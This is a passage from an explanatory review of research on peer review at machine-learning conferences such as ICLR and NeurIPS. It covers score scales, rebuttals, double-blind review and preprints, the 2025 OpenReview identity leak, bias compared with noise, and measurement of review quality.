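Arbuzov and colleagues also measured what share of the accepted papers belonged in the top 32% by quality. That share fell from 63.8% in 2026 to 58.4% in 2027, and the lower single-review correlation accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.4 percentage points lost. To separate the causes, they started from the simulated 2026 conference and changed one feature at a time. Having about three reviews per paper instead of nearly four lowered the share by 2.5 to 3.1 points, and replacing a six-level scale with a four-level one lowered it by 1.6 to 2.2. These figures are ranges because each effect depends on the order in which the changes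 are made.

When each paper gets only a few reviews on a coarse scale, many papers tie. In the simulation, 17% of papers averaged above 2.33 and 21% averaged exactly 2.33, the average of ratings such as 2, 2 and 3, so a conference accepting 32% would have to fill nearly half of its places from the tied papers. Even if reviewers made no errors, only 77.5% of the accepted papers would belong in the top 32%. About 24% of papers would be rated 3 or 4, so the conference would have to fill its other places at random from the papers rated 2, most of which are not in the top 32%.

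The scale may do less damage in practice, because area chairs can read the reviews to break ties, whereas the simulation breaks them at random. Reviews that arrived after November 6 would also reduce the loss.

ICLR had combined a four-point scale with about three reviews per paper once before, in 2020. Huang found that 24% of that year's papers got the same score from every reviewer, compared with 5% to 13% in other years. Among papers with three reviews in the 2027 snapshot, the share was again about 24%.

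### Papers that authors withdraw

Many authors withdraw their papers after seeing the first-round scores. They withdrew 21% of reviewed papers in 2023 and 25% in 2025. In 2023, the only year with dated records, about two-thirds of the withdrawals came within 15 days of the reviews' release, long before any decision. In 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the papers in the lowest tenth by score and 0.5% of those in the highest tenth.

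Most of the withdrawn papers would probably have been rejected anyway, but first-round scores are noisy enough to lead some authors to withdraw good papers. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that 256 of the papers withdrawn in 2025, about 9%, belonged in the top quarter by quality. This assumes that authors judged their chances only by the average score. The estimate would be too high if authors who knew their papers were weak were quicker to withdraw.

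Withdrawals also affect any measurement of agreement. Leaving withdrawn papers out of the 2025 data lowers the estimated first-round correlation from 0.22 to 0.16, even though the remaining reviews do not change. Studies that treat withdrawn papers differently can therefore report different trends from the same conference.

### How scores change after the first round

Both studies put the single-review correlation for final ratings in 2025 at 0.43, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final ratings from 2018 to 2025. The first-round correlation for 2025, however, was only 0.22. For 2023, saved copies show that the correlation rose from 0.27 in the week the reviews came out to 0.31 two weeks later and 0.43 at the end.

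Most reviewers don't change their scores. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared first-round and final ratings for about 73,000 reviews. In 2025, 75% stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9% overall, but by 48% for papers that ICLR chose for talks and 6% for rejected papers.

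These score changes can affect decisions because only a paper's rank matters when places are limited. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% by average score dropped out of that group after rebuttals, the authors' replies to reviewers. Kargaran and colleagues warn that their results are correlations and do not show what caused the changes.

Reviewers who start out lower than the others are the most likely to change their scores. Arbuzov and colleagues report that in 2025, reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other reviews, but lowered only 5% of those at least as far above it. About three in ten papers had a single low outlier among their reviews. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when that reviewer raised the score and 19% when the reviewer did not.

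The pattern differed at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied 3,870 reviews from that meeting and found that reviewers lowered 248 scores and raised 245. These changes probably had a modest effect on decisions. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an estimate that they affected the acceptance of only 6.6% of papers.

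When Gao and colleagues tried to predict which scores would change, the strongest predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the other reviewers' scores. The content of the authors' reply improved the predictions only a little, although it mattered more for borderline papers. They first attributed these results to "peer pressure" and a bias towards conformity. But an outlying score is also more likely to be a mistake, so a reviewer who corrects an error will usually move towards the others. In *Additional Notes*, Gao, Eger and colleagues later acknowledged that their data could not separate persuasion by other reviewers' arguments from pressure to match their scores. They suggested an experiment in which some reviewers see only the others' scores and some see only their comments.

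*Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) found that some score changes were predictable before the authors responded. The study used a language model to predict each first-round score from the review's text alone. Reviewers later raised their scores 31.9% of the time when the predicted score was higher than the actual one, and 8.3% of the time when it was lower. Some reviewers may have been close to a higher score from the start.

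Authors' replies still seem to matter. Arbuzov and colleagues also quote the same study's finding that reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when the authors replied and 2.7% when they did not. The gap overstates the effect of replying, because authors are more likely to reply when a paper has a chance of acceptance.

### Does the first speaker sway the discussion?

Reviewers could converge without learning anything by following whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this at ICML 2020 on borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. For a random half of the papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and then the most negative one to contribute. They reversed the order for the other half.

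They invited both reviewers to speak in each case so that a difference in acceptance rates would point to the order of speaking. If they had invited only the most positive reviewer, more supporters might have joined the discussion, and that alone could have helped the paper.

The trial found no evidence that speaking order affected acceptance, according to Huang and to Arbuzov and colleagues. This makes it less likely that discussions simply follow the first speaker, but reviewers could still move towards the average of the scores they see. They can do so without any discussion, because they can see the other reviews as soon as ICLR releases them. Kargaran and colleagues found that many score changes came within an hour of the release.

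### Would a second committee share the extra agreement?

Huang's final ratings and Arbuzov and colleagues' first-round ratings imply quite different rejection rates on a rerun. Suppose ICLR 2025 had accepted the top 32% of all reviewed papers, ranked by the average of four reviews. If opinions follow bell curves, the first-round correlation of 0.22 between reviewers implies that a second committee would reject about 45% of the accepted papers, while the final correlation of 0.43 implies about 32%. The lower estimate is right only if a second committee would also recognise whatever led the first committee's reviewers to agree more.

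The changes in variance show where the extra agreement came from. These figures are for the papers at ICLR 2025 that authors did not withdraw:

| | First-round ratings | Final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between papers | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Variance among one paper's reviews | 2.12 | 1.81 |
| Correlation between two reviews | 0.15 | 0.33 |

If only the variance among reviews of the same paper had changed, the correlation would have risen to at most 0.17. It rose mainly because reviewers raised their scores for papers that ICLR went on to accept, which widened the score differences between papers. The records do not show whether the higher scores led to the acceptances or whether some reviewers raised their scores after seeing which decision was likely.

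If the rise in agreement between reviewers from 0.15 to 0.33 carried over to other committees, the correlation between the average scores of two four-person committees would go from 0.41 to 0.66 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Agreement hardly changed between the real committees that Beygelzimer and colleagues compared at NeurIPS 2021, though uneven replies from the submitting authors may have hidden part of a real gain. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a study of 65 medical grant proposals in which discussion did not improve agreement between two panels. A rerun at ICLR would therefore probably be closer to the first-round estimate than to the final-rating one.

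### Whether rebuttals correct mistakes

Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation to show that agreement between reviewers can rise while the selection of papers gets worse. They simulated first-round ratings for papers of known quality, then replaced each rating with the final rating of a randomly chosen real review that had started at the same score and a similar distance from the other scores for its paper. The simulated reviewers could therefore react to each other's scores, but not to a good argument or any other new information about the paper.

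In the replay of 2025, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three-fifths of the real increase. About 21% of the accepted papers changed, compared with 26% when the real papers were ranked by score. But the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. By chance, some simulated reviewers raised their scores while others in the same position did not, and the papers that benefited overtook better ones.

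The method made this outcome likely, since random changes that ignore a paper's quality will rarely improve a ranking. The replay is therefore good evidence that reviewers can agree more without choosing better papers, but not that real rebuttals do harm. Real reviewers may learn that they misread a proof or overlooked an experiment, and several reviewers may respond to the same correction. Authors at ICLR can also improve the paper. The lopsided rise in scores is not a sign that weak reviewers gave in, because rebuttals contain only arguments in the paper's favour, so a reviewer who honestly changes their mind will usually raise the score.

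In the replay, about half of the papers that lost their places belonged in the top 32%, compared with a third of those that replaced them. Real rebuttals improve selection only if the papers they bring in are better on average than those they displace. Public scores cannot show whether they are, because they record that a reviewer moved from a 5 to a 6 but not whether the 5 was a mistake.

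## How well the identities of authors and reviewers are hidden

Reviewers can also agree on a paper because they all admire its authors. Double-blind review tries to prevent this by hiding the authors' names. How well it works depends on how strongly names sway reviewers and how often reviewers identify the authors anyway.

### The same papers with and without names

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always shown reviewers the authors' names. For its 2017 meeting, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers into two groups of 121. One group could see names and affiliations in the reviewing system and the other could not. Nearly all of the 500 papers got four reviews, two from each group. The organisers did not want a paper's chances to depend on the experiment, so they ended it once the scores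 were in, and the results concern reviewers' recommendations rather than acceptances.

Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the double-blind reviewers' scores and rankings. They then tested whether the authors' standing helped predict the single-blind reviewers' recommendations after accounting for that estimate.

| At least one author is | Odds multiplier | Chance of a positive recommendation |
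|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 1 | 14% |
| Famous (3 or more earlier WSDM papers and 100 or more publications) | 1.63 | 21% |
| At a top-50 university | 1.58 | 20% |
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 25% |

The multipliers apply to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For an ordinary paper of average quality, the model gives a 14% chance that a single-blind reviewer recommends acceptance, or odds of 0.14/0.86 = 0.16. A famous author raises the odds to 0.16 × 1.63 = 0.26, or a 21% chance, so the reviewer is about one and a half times as likely to recommend acceptance. The often-quoted multipliers of 1.76 for famous authors and 1.67 for top institutions come from an earlier version of the analysis.

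Papers with a female author had an odds multiplier of 0.78, which could be due to chance. When Tomkins and colleagues combined their result with those of six other studies, the disadvantage for women was statistically significant. However, some of those studies only compared a venue before and after it changed its rules.

Seeing authors' names also influenced which papers reviewers wanted to read. Single-blind reviewers bid on about 20 papers each, and double-blind reviewers bid on about 25. Single-blind reviewers were slightly more likely to bid on papers from top universities and companies.

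*The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) cites a critique of the experiment, in which Stelmakh, Shah and Singh objected that the statistical test can find bias where there is none. Two reviewers' opinions are a noisy measure of a paper's quality. If famous authors do write better papers, this measure captures only part of their advantage, and the test counts the rest as bias.

The correlation between two double-blind reviewers of the same paper was 0.38, so by the Spearman–Brown formula about 45% of the variation in their average was noise. By a rough calculation, even if single-blind reviewers ignored names completely, the test would still show the reported effect for famous authors if their papers were about three-quarters of a standard deviation better than other papers on the double-blind measure. That would be a large difference, so noise alone probably doesn't explain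 the result, but a smaller difference would still inflate the reported effect.

A single-blind reviewer may have bid on a paper because they admired the author's earlier work, while a double-blind reviewer could choose only by topic. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that the names may therefore have affected who reviewed a paper as well as how they judged it.

Most other experiments had similar results. In one that Tomkins and colleagues describe, 119 people reviewed a fabricated manuscript for an orthopaedics journal. It carried the names of two past presidents of the field's American academy, and reviewers who saw the names were more favourable. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, single-blind reviews favoured papers with more senior coauthors. But when Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 *American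 Economic Review* submissions to be reviewed with names visible or hidden, visible names made no significant difference to authors at the top and bottom institutions and helped those in the middle. Another experiment found that more productive authors got higher ratings when their names were hidden.

### What changed when ICLR hid the names

ICLR showed reviewers the authors' names until 2017 and has hidden them since 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, divided each year's submissions into thirds by how often other researchers had cited the authors. Papers by the most-cited third scored lower in 2018 than in 2017, while the other two thirds showed no clear change. There was no similar drop from 2018 to 2019, both double-blind years.

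The evidence for this effect is only moderate. Sun and colleagues turned to the comparison by thirds after a simple regression over the whole range of prestige showed no significant effect (*p* = 0.68). The lower scores had no detectable effect on acceptances, which Sun and colleagues think is because many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway.

Manzoor and Shah studied the same switch using difference-in-differences. They compared the change for papers from top-ranked institutions with the change for other papers over the same period, which removes anything that affected all papers equally. According to Shah, they found that reviewers had favoured the top-ranked institutions. Neither study can rule out that the papers had changed, for example if well-known groups submitted weaker work in 2018.

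After the switch, reviewers' scores for the same paper also varied more, most clearly for papers by well-known and moderately known authors. This fits Price's guess that double-blind review makes decisions less consistent. It may also help explain why Huang's estimates of agreement at ICLR were highest in 2017, the only single-blind year they cover.

Sun and colleagues argue that the decisions may nevertheless have improved. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 gained fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017, as one would expect if reviewers had become better at spotting weak work. However, authors also tended to post their papers later in 2018, when 55% of the papers in the data appeared online after the decision, compared with 12% in 2017. Authors may be slower to post work they are less proud of. Another possible explanation, which Sun and colleagues raise, is that double-blind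 reviewers are harsher on novel papers and that such papers take longer to gather citations.

*Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022), a summary for general readers, calls the small effect of double-blind review on prestige bias arguably disappointing. It adds that hiding names may also reduce gender bias or bias in favour of people similar to the reviewer, and that several small gains could add up.

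### How reviewers find out

Preprints are the most obvious way for reviewers to learn who wrote a paper. According to Shah, a little over half of the submissions to NeurIPS 2019 were on arXiv, and for 21% of those, at least one reviewer had seen the preprint. That is about one in nine of all submissions.

*To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh et al., 2022) surveyed reviewers at the 2021 editions of ICML and EC, a conference on economics and computation. ICML reviewers had already come across 8.4% of the preprints they were assigned. This figure counts each reviewer separately, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher NeurIPS figure. With about four reviewers per paper, roughly 29% of the preprints would have had at least one reviewer who had seen them, if sightings were independent. At EC, whose community is small and close-knit, people working on related topics had seen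 20.5% of the preprints they were asked about.

In an anonymous survey, 36% of respondents at ICML and 42% at EC said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to reply, so the true share could be higher. NeurIPS now has a clearly stated rule against searching, but Rastogi and colleagues note that neither ICML nor EC had one at the time.

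Preprints expose authors at higher-ranked institutions more, because these authors were more likely to post their papers early and reviewers were more likely to have seen their preprints. At ICML, reviewers had seen 10.9% of the preprints from institutions ranked in the top ten and 7.2% of the others. An author who expects to be hurt by being recognised can stay anonymous by not posting, but then gives up months of publicity and risks a rival publishing first.

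Conferences have set different rules on preprints. As of 2022, NeurIPS and ICML let authors post them at any time. ACL barred authors from posting or discussing a submission from a month before the deadline until the end of review. CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned advertising submissions on social media, and some engineering venues allowed no preprints before acceptance. In the ICML data, reviewers had already seen a preprint in 635 cases, and 292 of those involved papers posted in the month before the deadline. A rule like ACL's would have prevented at most those 292 cases (46%), and fewer if authors had posted earlier instead.

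Reviewers can also guess the authors from the paper itself. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three software conferences in 2016 to name an author if they thought they could.

| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no guess | 86% | 70% | 74% |
| Guesses that named at least one author correctly | 72% | 85% | 74% |
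| Papers for which at least one reviewer guessed correctly | 25% | 50% | 44% |

Most reviews were therefore blind, or at least the reviewer did not guess an author. But a paper has several reviewers, so at two of the conferences about half the papers had someone on the committee who knew or correctly guessed an author. Reviewers who called themselves experts guessed more often than those who called themselves knowledgeable, but were no more accurate.

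At ASE, reviewers guessing who wrote a paper most often relied on its topic, and next most often on obvious slips such as a reference to the authors' own earlier work, data or code. Authors can avoid such slips, but they can hardly hide that a paper continues a well-known line of research.

At PLDI, the acceptance rate was 7% for papers where no reviewer guessed an author, 22% for papers with a correct guess and 25% for papers with only wrong guesses. Wrong guesses went with acceptance just as strongly as correct ones, so the pattern is weak evidence that reviewers favoured authors they recognised. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to associate good work with well-known researchers, and so are more willing to guess when they like a paper.

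A possible compromise is to reveal authors' names to each reviewer after they have submitted their review. ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science, tried this in 2023. Shah examined 451 reviews whose writers could not yet see other reviews. Reviewers changed 32 of the scores (7.1%) after learning who the authors were, and the changes had no detectable relation to the rank of the authors' institutions. At WSDM, double-blind reviewers who learned the names before the discussion changed their scores about as often as reviewers who had known the names from the start. Names may have less influence once a reviewer has committed to an opinion, although the ITCS reviewers also knew that researchers would analyse their changes.

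### Do recognisable authors do better?

Two 2026 studies used ICLR's public records to test whether preprints bring back the advantage that double-blind review removes. Both compared papers that were already online with papers that were not.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied area chairs' decisions on 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025. They chose papers with average scores close to the level at which ICLR accepted half of submissions, where area chairs have the most discretion. At the same scores, ICLR was less likely to accept papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. It was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint and 0.2 among papers without one.

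Ibrahim and colleagues found no comparable disadvantage overall for authors from non-Western or poorer countries, and their results for gender differed in direction between the two halves of the data.

Area chairs read more than the scores, so a gap in acceptance rates at equal scores could reflect real differences between papers. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by looking at how often the papers were later cited. If area chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher bar, those authors' accepted papers, and some of their rejected ones, should have been better than average for their scores. But their papers gained fewer citations than others with the same scores, whether ICLR had accepted or rejected them.

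This does not show that the area chairs were unbiased. Prestige itself attracts citations, which could hide a higher bar for authors without it. And if an area chair used a famous institution as a reasonably accurate clue to quality, the bias would not show up in later citations, because the papers would turn out about as well as expected. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this a plausible reading of their results. Double-blind review is still meant to prevent this kind of judgment, because an unknown author with an equally good paper would be less likely to get in.

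The gap is also uncertain. When Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels among each year's papers, differences as large as the one from 2021 to 2025 came up often (*p* = 0.27). In the 2026 data, which they collected after fixing their methods, the gap was 2.8 points and harder to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.033). Authors at institutions ranked 11th to 25th had a larger advantage than those in the top ten, which is odd if area chairs reward prestige. The ranking also counts industrial laboratories as less prestigious, although WSDM reviewers favoured companies most. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so papers with and without one may differ in other ways.

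In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' scores at ICLR 2026. They sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and averaged the tiers of each paper's authors. A one-tier rise in prestige was associated with a score 0.050 points higher among papers that had no preprint until after the decisions, and 0.071 points higher among papers that had one before reviewing began (*p* = 0.008 for the difference). When they used only the first author's institution, the difference between the two groups was smaller and could be due to chance.

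Preprints strengthen the link between prestige and scores only slightly, adding at most 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between the bottom tier and the top. More than two-thirds of the link was present without a preprint, probably because well-known institutions produce better papers on average or because reviewers guessed who the authors were. Authors with preprints also came from more prestigious institutions, so Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound. They also cite an earlier analysis of five years of ICLR, in which posting a preprint early had little effect on acceptance, and the effect was about the same for authors of every reputation.

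### When the reviewers' names leaked

In November 2025 a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs at ICLR and several other conferences.

ICLR learned of the bug on the morning of November 27, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total by the conference's count, and the data were circulating online. The next day the organisers found that one person had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and there were signs of collusion between authors and reviewers. People may have known about the bug since November 11, so any score change during the discussion period was suspect.

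ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair. It didn't start again with new reviewers because that would have been too much work and would have disrupted other conferences. The new area chairs read the original reviews and any discussion that had taken place, and judged how the discussion would have ended. The organisers put them in groups of three so they could consult one another on difficult papers.

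In its retrospective, ICLR reported that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the response had worked. This shows that the new area chairs didn't decide erratically, but not whether they reached the decisions that a normal discussion would have produced. ICLR also banned members of its community who had taken part in the misconduct and rejected their papers.

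The other conferences mostly responded with warnings and funding. ACL warned that anyone who used the leaked names could be banned for several years. ICML doubled its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for more staff and better security audits.

The breach affects what the two studies of preprints can show about 2026. The ratings that Zhao and colleagues describe as final are the restored ones from before the discussion. This helps their study, because the leak had not yet influenced those ratings. The 2026 gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found is harder to interpret, because area chairs made their decisions after many authors' names had leaked, and the scores no longer reflected the authors' replies. If authors at top institutions wrote more convincing replies, a fair area chair would have accepted more of their papers at the same restored score.

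### Bias compared with noise

For any one paper, luck in the choice of reviewers matters far more than who wrote it. At ICLR 2025, reviews of the same paper had a variance of about 2, so the average of four reviews had a random error of about 0.7 points. A visible name seems to add at most about a quarter of that between the least and most prestigious institutions. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 disagreed on whether to accept 23% of papers, whereas the larger of Ibrahim and colleagues' two estimates for 2021 to 2025 is a change of 1.6 percentage points in the chance of acceptance, and only for borderline papers.

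Noise in peer review is easy to mistake for bias. Two NeurIPS committees working under identical rules shared only about half of their acceptances. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that the top-rated submissions under single-blind and double-blind review overlapped by only 40%, but most of the difference between those two lists was probably luck.

These comparisons come mainly from a conference that already hides names, so they do not show that letting every reviewer see names would do little harm. At WSDM, the effect of a famous author or top institution was equivalent to 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations of a paper's measured quality. Even if the test exaggerated this effect, it is not negligible compared with the noise.

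The main reply is that luck evens out over many papers, while bias always falls on the same people. This is right about groups, but for most individuals luck remains the bigger problem throughout their careers. About half of borderline papers with a preprint get in, and the gap for these papers is 3.4 points. A disadvantaged author who submits 100 of them will lose 3.4 acceptances on average, but luck will typically move the total by about 5 in either direction. Bias would outweigh luck only after more than 200 such papers, which is more than most researchers write. For a group of authors with 5,000 such papers between them, the expected loss is 170 acceptances, and luck typically moves the total by only about 35. A doctoral student with two or three papers gets too few decisions for luck to even out.

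Resubmission does not remove the bias either. Suppose a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference, and an equally good paper by less prestigious authors has a 21.6% chance. After three attempts, the first paper has a 58% chance of having been accepted somewhere and the second has a 52% chance, so the gap has grown from 3.4 to 6 percentage points. *The present and future of peer review* argues more broadly that small biases can accumulate into large disparities. An early acceptance can help a researcher get a job or computing power, which makes the next paper easier to write.

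Random error and bias that reviewers share need different remedies. Hiding names reduces the bias but not the random error. Collecting four times as many reviews per paper would halve the random error in the average score, but any shared bias would stay the same and make up a larger part of the remaining error.

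## How much the quality of reviews varies

Reviewers' scores differ partly because some reviewers do the job better than others. A good reviewer checks whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, places the work among earlier research, and gives reasons that other people can test. If a reviewer objects that a theorem fails when the samples are correlated, the authors can answer and the area chair can see who is right. A complaint about "limited novelty" is hard to answer or check unless the reviewer names the earlier work.

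The quality of a review is hard to measure. Checking whether an objection is right can take as long as reviewing the paper, so researchers usually ask authors, editors or other reviewers to rate the review instead.

### Reviewing the reviews

In the largest test of such ratings, at NeurIPS 2022, 7,740 volunteers gave 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*). The volunteers were authors rating the reviews of their own papers, area chairs, fellow reviewers of the same paper, and outsiders with relevant expertise. They gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7, and also rated how well the reviewer had understood the paper, covered it, supported the judgments and given constructive feedback.

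Goldberg and colleagues then took pairs of people who had rated the same two reviews and counted how often they disagreed about which was better. The pairs disagreed roughly 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. On the same measure, reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed about papers 25% to 30% of the time. Both figures leave out ties, which are often close calls, so they probably make people look more consistent than they are.

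The study also fitted the three-part score model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for papers. Among raters other than authors, the quality that raters agree on explains about 34% of the variation in a review's ratings, the rater's leniency explains 15%, and personal opinion explains the other half. Two people's ratings of the same review should therefore correlate at about 0.34, not much higher than the 0.25 to 0.31 for two NeurIPS reviews of the same paper.

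Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether people mistake length for quality. They padded ten reviews by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then showed one version or the other to 458 people who had not handled the paper. The originals averaged 3.73 out of 7 and the padded versions 4.29. Marks for coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, though the padded reviews covered nothing new. This bias matters more now that reviewers can have an LLM produce the padding.

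Authors also preferred reviews that favoured their papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length and had similar ratings from non-authors, but the authors rated the favourable one 1.4 points higher on average. The other groups of raters showed no strong preference for favourable reviews, so the gap is unlikely to mean that the negative reviews were worse.

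The ratings contain some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which journal reviewers whom editors rated higher found more of the deliberate flaws in a fictitious manuscript (correlation 0.53). But a conference that rewarded or penalised reviewers based on one rating per review would often pick the wrong people.

### Who writes the better reviews

Some reviewers seem to be consistently better than others. Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), a collection of short reports on research about journals, includes a study of 2,220 reviews that editors rated from 1 to 5. Differences between reviewers explained 41% of the variation in ratings that remained after accounting for the editor and the manuscript.

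Good reviewers are harder to identify in advance. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared survey answers from 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted better reviews. But another of the 1997 abstracts found that reviewers trained in statistics or epidemiology received slightly higher ratings, and that ratings fell by a standard deviation between the ages of 30 and 50.

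ICML tried recruiting beginners as reviewers in 2020. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, asked students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, to review one unpublished paper each. They received 134 reviews and invited the 52 people who wrote the best ones to review for ICML, with a senior researcher available to answer questions. Only 12% of the 52 would have met ICML's usual requirements for volunteers.

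| | Novices | Other ICML reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted at least one review by the extended deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Took part in a paper's discussion | 68% | 58% |
| Updated the review after the authors' reply | 61% | 43% |
| Average rating by area chairs, from 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2.08 |

The area chairs didn't know which reviewers were novices, but the results don't show that beginners in general review better than experts, because the organisers had picked the best of the volunteers, mentored them, and given them three papers each instead of an average of 5.4. The novices also got papers that suited them better. They had asked for 99% of the papers they got, compared with 88% for other reviewers.

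The area chairs may also have been rewarding length. In the padding trial, area chairs rated the longer reviews 0.39 points higher on the seven-point scale, or 6.5% of its range. The novices' lead was 9% of the range of ICML's scale. But padding had nearly tripled the length of the reviews, while the novices' reviews were only two-thirds longer than other people's, so length probably explains only part of their lead. People may also try harder the first time they review. Stelmakh and colleagues note that first-time reviewers at NeurIPS 2020 also got slightly higher ratings than experienced ones.

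Lateness is only a weak sign of a less careful review. The late reviews at NeurIPS in 2014 were shorter, less confident and more generous than the others, but Cortes and Lawrence put each effect at around 5%. The late reviewers may have been more generous because someone who reads quickly will probably find fewer faults.

### Past rejections and citations of the reviewer

A conscientious reviewer can still be swayed by something other than the paper's merits. The novices who reviewed a trial paper for ICML were also unknowingly taking part in a second experiment. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (*Prior and Prejudice*, 2020) added a short checklist to the first page of each paper, and for a random half of the reviewers the checklist stated that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019.

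The analysis covered 133 reviews of 19 papers. Reviewers who saw the notice gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). The gap was largest for technical quality and smallest for originality. Both groups were equally confident.

A new committee is most useful when it judges a paper independently. One could defend the novices, since an earlier rejection is some evidence that a paper is weak, but if a committee defers to the previous one, a single unlucky rejection hurts the paper's chances everywhere else, and resubmission no longer protects unusual work. A fall of 0.78 points in a paper's average score could easily change the decision, since only about half a point separated likely rejections from likely acceptances at NeurIPS in 2014.

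Reviewers can learn that a paper was rejected before, since ICLR publishes the papers it rejects and some conferences have asked authors to declare earlier submissions. The experiment included only junior researchers, so it is unclear whether senior reviewers would react as strongly.

Reviewers also seem to favour papers that cite them. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) used first-round ratings from the ICML 2020 and EC 2021 conferences. They compared ratings of the same paper by reviewers it cited and reviewers it did not, so the paper's quality could not explain the difference. They also adjusted for the reviewers' expertise, seniority and interest in the paper.

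At EC, reviewers scored papers that cited their work 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale. At ICML, which used a six-point scale, the difference was 0.16 points in a regression covering 1,031 papers and 0.42 in a stricter comparison of closely matched reviewers on 60 papers. Stelmakh and colleagues calculate that one extra point from one reviewer improves a paper's position in the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.23 points would improve it by 2% or 3%.

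Authors chose whom to cite, so this was not an experiment. A reviewer whose work a paper builds on may favour it because they sincerely think that line of research more important than other people do, rather than to reward the citation. Either way, conferences cannot easily avoid the problem, because the researchers a paper cites are often the best qualified to review it. EC's organisers had assigned more reviewers whom the papers cited, partly because earlier work had linked being cited to writing better reviews.

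### Errors that reviewers miss

Medical journals have tested reviewers more directly, by sending them papers with deliberate errors. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues reported sending a fictitious drug trial to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Fiona Godlee and colleagues, whose early results are among the 1997 abstracts, added weaknesses to a real paper that a medical journal had accepted. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, on several altered papers.

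| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors in the paper | Average share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | about 200 | 10 | about a third |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about a quarter |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 | 9 | 29% |

Nobody in Godlee's experiment commented on more than five of the eight weaknesses. In Baxt's experiment, 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Schroter and colleagues also trained some of their reviewers, but the training had only a small effect.

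These shares may understate what reviewers can spot, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. But that doesn't explain why the few reviewers who recommended accepting Baxt's fictitious trial had found only about 17% of its major errors.

A committee catches more errors than a single reviewer. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one of them will notice it 66% of the time. But two such committees would both catch it only 43% of the time. Both would miss it 12% of the time, and only one would catch it the remaining 45%. Real errors vary in how obvious they are, which would make the committees agree more often than this. Still, missed errors could clearly cause some disagreement. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 also rarely flagged the same ethical concerns.

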